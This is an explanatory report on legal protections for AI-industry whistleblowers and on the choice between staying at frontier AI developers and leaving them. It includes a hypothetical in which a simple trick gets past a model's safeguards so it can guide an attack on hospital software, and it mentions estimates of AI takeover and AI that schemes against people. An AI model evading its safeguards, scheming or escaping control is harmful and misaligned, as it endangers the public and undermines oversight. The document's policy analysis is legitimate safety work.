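The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers more people than any of the American laws. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders, volunteers and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over a whistleblower's report. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of the largest models, opened an online tool that accepts anonymous reports and lets officials reply without learning the sender's name.

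The Directive protects reports of breaches, and a danger is not in itself a breach. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so releasing a model with a serious known danger may be a breach. The Directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without breaking it. An employee in Paris could therefore often describe a safety problem as a legal one when a colleague in San Francisco could not.

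European law protects some disclosures to the public. An employee may go to a journalist if official channels have failed to act in time, or straight away if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. If the employer then punishes the employee, the employer must prove that the report was not the reason. An employee based in California can send a report to the EU's AI Office, but probably couldn't use European law to challenge a dismissal.

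British law protects reports about danger to any individual's health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken the law. The worker must reasonably believe that the report is in the public interest. Workers qualify for protection most easily by telling their employer. They can also report to the regulators on an official list, each for matters within its remit, and to members of Parliament on the same matters. The list has no dedicated AI regulator, so someone at Google DeepMind's London office who wants to report a dangerous model has to guess which body is responsible for it.

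A British worker who takes a concern to a journalist must meet stricter conditions to be protected. They must usually have raised the matter already or have good reason to fear punishment or a cover-up, and the disclosure must be reasonable in the circumstances. The conditions are looser for an exceptionally serious failure. A contract can't remove these rights, so Google's ban on criticism could not lawfully prevent a protected disclosure. The ban could still deter employees who aren't sure they meet all the conditions.

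### The bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would cover current and former employees and contractors throughout the AI industry, with no threshold for computing power. They could report three kinds of problem:

1. A violation of federal law connected with AI.
2. A failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.
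3. A security weakness that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology.

The bill would protect reports to managers, regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress, but not to the media. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could sue in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The employee could win reinstatement, double back pay and damages, and would benefit from the divided burden of proof. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force the dispute into arbitration.

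Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board about weak security closely fits the third kind of report the bill would protect. But the bill would probably not have protected him for sharing a document with outside researchers, or Tomek Korbak for communicating with METR, because neither disclosure went to an official or to someone inside the company.

#### The danger standard

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees, and courts have interpreted it for decades. They look at how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, who led the United States Park Police, told The Washington Post that staff shortages were putting people at risk in parks and on roads. Her department dismissed her. She won her job back in 2011, after appeals that depended partly on whether she had described a substantial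 and specific danger. Her case shows that the danger doesn't have to be catastrophic and that winning can take years.

A warning about a particular model due for release would probably meet this standard if test results supported it, but a warning that AI might eventually escape human control probably would not. Bullock and Arnold expect highly speculative fears to go unprotected, "for better or worse".

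The words "failure to appropriately respond" make the bill's version harder to satisfy. As Gitau and colleagues point out, a whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The company could cite almost any response, such as a new filter or a planned meeting, to argue that the employee was unprotected. They recommend deleting the phrase, which no other federal whistleblower law contains. This recommendation seems right. If Congress wants employees to give the company a chance to respond first, it could copy New York's clearer rule.

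#### The other two proposals

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so the amendment has a better chance of becoming law than a separate bill. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, but Grassley's original bill already covers them.

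The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, has similar remedies but protects fewer disclosures. It defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law and drops the separate protection for reports of weak security. The sponsors' summary from Trahan's office also mentions only violations of federal AI law.

However, the draft protects any other disclosure that would qualify under the law for federal employees, which covers reports of substantial and specific dangers. A court might read this as protecting AI employees who report such dangers, regardless of how the company responded. Or it might decide that a law about government workers doesn't apply to employees of a private company. Congress could remove the doubt by writing the danger standard into the bill.

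The FRONTIER Act grew out of this draft but leaves out its whistleblower section. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the omission odd, because the bill would create a confidential way for members of the public to report incidents. An employee could also use it to report, but the bill would not stop the company from dismissing them for doing so.

None of these protections had become law by early December 2026. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a tracking page updated in June, showed no action on Grassley's bill since the Senate sent it to a committee in May 2025. The Great American AI Act was still a draft, and Congress had not finished the defence bill. Grassley's bill and the other pending bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January.

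#### What even the strongest bill leaves out

Grassley's bill would not protect reports that a company broke state law, so an employee who told a federal official that a developer had violated SB 53 might have to rely on California's protections. The bill would also cover only the company's employees and contractors. Researchers at organizations such as METR often test models under unpaid partnerships, so they could see a developer misreport their results and have no whistleblower protection.

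Another problem is whether back pay includes unvested shares. Suppose a researcher earns $300,000 a year in salary and $700,000 in shares that vest over time, and is out of work for a year after being dismissed. Double back pay would be $600,000 if it covered only salary and $2 million if it also covered the shares. Gitau and colleagues say the case law on unvested equity is unsettled and want the bill to state explicitly that back pay includes it.

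They also want the bill to forbid threats to a worker's immigration status. A foreign employee on the common H-1B visa usually has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave the country, and a court case won't be over by then. The bill also has no fine for retaliation. Gitau and colleagues propose a fine of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation, which for a large developer could be far more than California's $10,000.

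### One week before release

Suppose a tester at an AI developer in San Francisco finds that a simple trick gets past the safeguards on a model due for release next week. The model can then guide an ordinary criminal through an attack on hospital software. The tester thinks an attack could kill several patients and cost tens of millions of dollars. The tester's manager has read the results and considers the safeguards good enough. The company has followed its safety framework and described its tests accurately, so it has broken no American law.

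The table shows whether each law would protect a report about the danger, assuming the tester is an employee who works where that law applies.

| Law | Manager | Regulator | Legislator | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley | No | No | No | No |
| US labour law | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| California section 1102.5 | No | No | No | No |
| SB 53 | No | No | No | No |
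| New York section 740 | Yes | Yes, normally after telling the employer | Yes, normally after telling the employer | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | If the tester reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act | If the tester reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act | On the same terms as a journalist | If there is also an imminent danger or official channels have failed |
| UK whistleblower law | Yes | Yes, if the danger is within the regulator's remit | Yes, on the same matters | Sometimes, under stricter conditions |
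| AI Whistleblower Protection Act and defence-bill amendment (not law) | If the company failed to respond appropriately | If the company failed to respond appropriately | If the company failed to respond appropriately | No |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No |

The tester would have a good claim in the company's New York office and almost none in San Francisco. California's SB 53 wouldn't protect the tester, because a person would direct the attack and the expected harm is too small. If the model could carry out the attack unsupervised and might seriously injure more than 50 people, SB 53 would protect a covered employee who told a manager, the state's attorney general or a federal authority. It probably wouldn't protect an employee who wrote to a member of Congress, who may not count as a "federal authority".

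Now suppose the company had published a report falsely claiming that it had tested the final safeguards against this trick. The false statement could violate SB 53, and section 1102.5 would then protect any California employee who reported it to a manager or a regulator. A lawyer advising the tester would therefore look for a broken promise, even if the tester cared mainly about the hospitals.

Bullock and Arnold warned California that if the law protected reports of danger only when a company had broken its own policies, companies would avoid adopting strong policies. SB 53 has a milder form of this problem, since a vague framework leaves staff with fewer violations to report.

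Even a protected report might not affect a model's release. The monthly update from SB 53's internal channel could arrive three weeks after the launch. California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act when a company has broken no law, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Whistleblower laws mostly compensate people for retaliation, and someone other than the whistleblower needs the power to delay a release.

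### The case against broader protection

Bullock and Arnold, who support Grassley's bill, accept that too broad a law might protect a disgruntled employee who takes technical secrets to a competitor. Limiting protection to reports made inside the company or to officials greatly reduces that risk, because regulators don't compete with the company. Officials can still lose secrets, so Bullock and Arnold suggest a secure government office or hotline for AI reports.

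Federal trade secret law gives immunity to a person who discloses secrets to an official in confidence to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law. Grassley's bill protects only "lawful" acts, so a company might argue that a tester who reported such a danger by handing over secret test results had broken trade secret law and lost the bill's protection. Congress would probably have to extend the immunity to these reports for the danger standard to work properly.

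Mistaken alarms are harder to avoid because of the unilateralist's curse. If 200 employees each have an independent 1% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will. If that person tells a regulator, an official can ask for the company's evidence and close the case. If they tell a newspaper and publish the details of an attack, nobody can undo the mistake. This is a good reason to treat disclosures to regulators and journalists differently, as the European and British laws do, but it doesn't justify leaving confidential reports to regulators unprotected.

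Companies might also share less. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, a law firm's alert about a different proposal, suggested that contractors could hesitate to show the Pentagon unfinished models if people could report the models' flaws widely. A developer might likewise let fewer of its own staff see test results, which would be a loss because colleagues often catch each other's errors. But companies have a reason to keep sharing results with their engineers, since hiding them makes it harder to build a good product.

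Finally, an employee who expects to lose their job for poor work could make a report to gain protection. The existing burden of proof handles this fairly well, because a company with honest records can show that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Gitau and colleagues would go further and have the law presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. Safety researchers may report problems so often that the presumption would never expire. The company could still rebut it, but Congress might do better to apply it only to the first report of each danger.

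## What does speaking out achieve, and is it better to stay or leave?

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. The researchers typically spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, reading interviews and news reports and filling in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the report.

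| Outcome or motive | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| First report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report went outside the organisation | At least 83% |

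The lower figure in each range counts only the clear cases, and the upper one adds those where the evidence was missing. The last two rows suggest that many whistleblowers go to outsiders after an internal report fails. The high figure for moral motives may be inflated, since whistleblowers have reason to describe themselves as principled. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case. Whistleblowers often had both moral motives and grudges, and a report made partly out of a grudge can still be true.

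Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is seriously biased. Every whistleblower in it got attention, and most became famous, so the study can't show how often speaking out works. It may overstate retaliation, because a vindictive employer makes a better news story, or understate it, because it misses people whom companies quietly dismissed and the press ignored. Even a random sample of 30 would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

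The cases also moved slowly compared with the release of an AI model, where an employee who objects may have only days to act. When the wrongdoing was continuing and had a known end date, it typically lasted about three years, so a whistleblower who waited several months could still help to stop it.

Beri and Baker want governments to set up an office for AI whistleblowers and pay them a share of any fine that results from their report. The SEC already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30%. Beri and Baker suggest a higher share for AI if fines are not large enough, because AI staff may give up very lucrative careers. The reward must stay below the fine, or an employee and a company could break the law together and split the profit.

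Fines would have to rise a great deal for rewards to match what an employee can lose. A 30% share of the maximum fine under SB 53 is $300,000, but Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of equity at OpenAI. Matching that would have required a fine of about $6.7 million. Rewards also attract useless reports. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid 47 people, so an AI office would need enough staff to find the few useful ones.

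An employee promised a share of a fine gets nothing if the company has broken no law. The most widely read warning from an AI employee so far included no claim that anyone had broken the law.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old from Britain, spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces all seven of his posts.

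Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. He said the people building it sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that some executives expressed more fear in private than to the press. He thought many OpenAI staff had not really absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic staff had, but believed nobody else would act responsibly with self-improving AI, so they had to build it first. He called this a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

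He thought the recent hacking incidents had made agreements among American developers more likely, but that preventing a global race might require something as costly as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also asked researchers at the companies to consider demanding different conditions instead of staying quiet.

The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). By 13 September they had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI, the blogger paddo noted in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). X can count the same person more than once, so the audience was probably smaller, but it was still very large for a little-known researcher.

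Coxon's colleagues made his warning much harder to dismiss. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) notes that earlier resignations had not drawn such public support from current employees.

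Hubinger and Marks both stayed at Anthropic. Their agreement is better evidence than a second resignation would have been, because they had no departure to justify and were criticising their own employer's readiness. There is no public sign that Anthropic punished either of them.

### How well Coxon's account holds up

Coxon published no documents and described no incidents that were new to outsiders. He reported what colleagues believed, based on private conversations that outsiders can't check. Hubinger also confirmed less than many readers may have assumed. His estimate covered the next ten years, not the period to 2030, and he judged Anthropic more kindly than Coxon did, saying it was "trying its best".

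Insiders disagree about the size of the danger too. Coxon later said it was more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical answer was 5% for extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. These figures describe different events, but they differ enough to show that working at a developer isn't enough to know how large the danger is. Employees know much more than outsiders about how their company behaves, but they have less of an advantage in predicting what a future model will do to the world.

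Sceptics have long suspected AI companies of talking about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Coxon denied that the fear was a marketing stunt, and he left two months before his equity was due to vest, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Giving up that money suggests he was sincere, though it can't show that he was right.

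A month later, on 5 October, he made his most useful claim for an investigator in testimony to the New York City Council. He said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*). An auditor could test this by measuring how long engineers spend reviewing the code and how many faults they catch.

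### Attention, promises and law

The hearing was the council's first since 2022 at which all 51 members were entitled to sit. Coxon came voluntarily, while Turner and Kokotajlo testified remotely under subpoena. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sent policy or safety staff, some after the speaker, Julie Menin, had warned that she could compel them. Elon Musk's AI company stayed away despite a subpoena. When Menin asked the companies to put a number on the worst-case risk, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know and that even 1% would be unacceptable (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

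Menin wanted whistleblowers to be "protected, rewarded and heard", according to Chen (2026) in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*. The council was considering ten bills. One would pay whistleblowers part of any fines that result from their reports, and another would require outside validation of some systems before anyone could deploy them in the city, The Straits Times reported in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The validation bill goes further than any state law on frontier models, but a city has little power over a model that a company trains and uses internally in California.

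Senator Bernie Sanders said the day after Coxon's posts that he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were backing another bill, which would let regulators demand safety tests and block models that posed a catastrophic risk. The newspaper credited Coxon and Hubinger but offered no evidence beyond the timing, and four days is very little time to draft a bill and find sponsors from both parties. Two other bills with emergency powers had already reached Congress in July, before Coxon was known outside the industry. By early December Congress had passed no law that would let officials stop a model.

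Company leaders responded faster. Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo. Within days he called the speed of AI progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down", as CBS News put it in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*. Sam Altman and Musk also said development should slow. On 12 September Altman promised outside auditors a place inside OpenAI, and by November Anthropic had begun working with evaluators inside the company.

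The evaluators are the most concrete change in company conduct to follow the resignation, but Coxon probably wasn't the only cause. The Hugging Face hack, METR's report on it and OpenAI's first training pauses all came before his posts. His posts may have influenced when executives spoke more than what they eventually did. The race he complained about continued. Nolan reported that on 28 August OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, and Coxon's warning did not lead its leaders to cancel the training.

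Coxon had almost no effect on legislation in three months. Judging him on that alone would be too harsh, since laws usually take much longer and his testimony may still influence them. But his audience of 100 million is a poor measure of success, because he wanted companies to stop doing something.

### Other resignations

Jan Leike led OpenAI's superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, and both left in May 2024. Leike posted that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team. Less than two weeks after his posts, it set up a Safety and Security Committee, which initially included Altman. OpenAI was also facing a scandal over its exit agreements at the time, so it is unclear how much Leike influenced the decision. He joined Anthropic and continued similar research there.

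Several people left AI companies in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published a letter warning that the world was in danger from several connected crises, including AI. He said he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he did not accuse Anthropic of a particular failure, so the company had nothing specific to correct. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT and explained her reasons in The New York Times. Her complaint was specific, but OpenAI had started testing the advertisements by then. Two co-founders of xAI also left that month without making a public safety complaint. News reports sometimes grouped these departures together, which made them look more like a coordinated protest than they were.

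David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Robinson's criticism carried weight because outsiders depend on those reports to judge OpenAI's models. The company dismissed three safety researchers around the same time, so it lost several experienced critics within weeks.

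None of these resignations is known to have stopped a release. Former OpenAI staff had their quickest clear success over the exit agreements, which the company changed within a week of Vox's first report. In that case, the public could read the documents, the terms were hard to defend, and OpenAI could change them without giving up much. None of this is true of a demand that a company slow down the development of its main product.

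### The case for leaving

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, published an appeal to staff at frontier developers, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026). He argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it could conflict with their main goal of shipping the next model. He did not expect governments to regulate in time. He also rejected the claim that a company must win the race because only it would use AI responsibly, because he thought none of them was prepared to build AI safely.

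Bengio said that for years he had played down the risks because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He thinks people at the companies may be reasoning the same way. He quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen and tried only to make their own part of it as safe as possible. Employees with valuable shares have another reason to find the arguments for staying persuasive. In September Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

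Bengio also has an interest in whether people stay or leave. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI that does not scheme against people, and he told his readers that it needed staff. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. His interest doesn't make his argument wrong, and LawZero gives people who leave another place to work.

### The case for staying

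Bengio accepts that there are real reasons to stay, including far better access to information and resources. An employee who leaves can no longer read the test results, question a weak safeguard or tell an auditor where to look. Their knowledge also soon goes out of date. Kokotajlo told the council that OpenAI had taken days to notice the Hugging Face attack, but he had left the company in 2024, so he could not have learned this from his own work there.

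The people who leave over safety are also likely to be those who cared most about it. The economist Albert Hirschman described in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) how, when an organisation gets worse, its most demanding members often leave first, and it loses the critics who would have fought hardest to improve it. If every worried researcher took Bengio's advice, the remaining staff would be less likely to object to the next release, sign a petition or warn a board member. Hirschman also saw that managers listen more carefully to people who might leave, so a safety team that would never resign has little to bargain with.

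Critics inside a company can sometimes change its decisions, as William Saunders and his colleagues did with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Turner told the council that he tried and failed to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon. He sent Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures, but Google signed while its senior policy staff were still reviewing them, he said. He later left the company.

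### What each side has to assume

The disagreement depends largely on what one employee can influence and who would replace them. If a safety researcher has a 2% chance each year of preventing a serious mistake, and a replacement would have a 1% chance, staying adds one percentage point. Staying adds nothing if the replacement would be just as careful and outspoken, however important the job is.

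| | Leaving is better if | Staying is better if |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Managers usually overrule the employee, or use their presence to reassure the public | The employee's objections sometimes change a decision |
| Replacement | The company would struggle to replace their technical work | The company would replace them with someone less willing to object |
| Work elsewhere | They could do more for a regulator, an auditor or a nonprofit | They would lose the access that makes them useful |

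Bengio's argument works best for employees who are hard to replace as engineers but have little influence as critics, while the case for staying works best for those who are easy to replace as engineers but influential as critics. Many people who defend staying say that the company would hire someone else to do the same harm, but it may also find someone else to do their safety work. They need a reason to think that their replacement would build models just as well and object less. That is plausible for a safety researcher on a team with few other critics, and less so for one of several hundred people who hold similar views.

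The case for leaving applies fairly well to Coxon. His work made models more capable, he had no obvious power over releases, and his resignation reached an audience that an internal memo could not have. Hubinger has a better case for staying because he leads a safety team and can speak publicly without resigning. His case for staying would be much weaker if Anthropic stopped him from publishing his concerns or regularly ignored his team's results.

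Joe Benton took a middle option, leaving Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an outside evaluator. He explained the move in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He thinks competition pushes every frontier developer to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. Outside evaluators badly need people who know how these companies work, so this kind of move seems better than leaving the field. But METR depends on help from people inside the developers, so Benton will be more effective if some of his former colleagues stay at Anthropic.

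An employee who stays could write down in advance what would make them resign, such as a launch without a promised safeguard, and give the list to a friend outside the company. An engineer who would have refused a risk in January may accept it by December after getting used to several smaller ones, and the list would make that change easier to notice.

### Acting together

Employees who act together don't each need to be irreplaceable, as the OpenAI staff letter of November 2023 showed.

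Employee protests against Project Maven in 2018 led Google to let its Pentagon contract end. Google had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, which was little to give up compared with losing scarce AI researchers. But other companies, including Palantir, continued the work, so the protests did not stop the military from using the technology. Staff at one AI developer may face the same problem if they block a model that a rival is ready to sell.

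A similar protest at Amazon failed. In 2018 about 450 employees signed a letter asking the company to stop selling Rekognition, its facial recognition software, to the police because they worried that officers would use it for mass surveillance. Amazon kept selling it, and Andy Jassy, who then ran its cloud business, defended the decision to staff. The signers were a tiny fraction of more than half a million workers, and most of them could not threaten the business by leaving. Amazon suspended police use in June 2020, during the national protests over the murder of George Floyd. The employees may have made the suspension more likely, but the company acted only when it also faced public anger and the prospect of regulation.

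In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to such concerns. The hacking incidents explain the pauses at least as well, since both companies needed to find out what had gone wrong. But a protest across several companies could avoid the weakness of the Maven protest, because a rival can't take over the work as easily if its own staff also object.

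Bengio's appeal asks each reader to decide alone, which lets a company replace people one at a time. Employees who agree with him could instead promise to resign only if, say, 300 colleagues made the same promise. Nobody would give up a job for a protest that failed to attract support, and the company would have a reason to negotiate before it lost anyone. The organisers would have to keep the names secret until they had enough, because managers who saw the list early could dismiss the first signers, whom American labour law might not protect.
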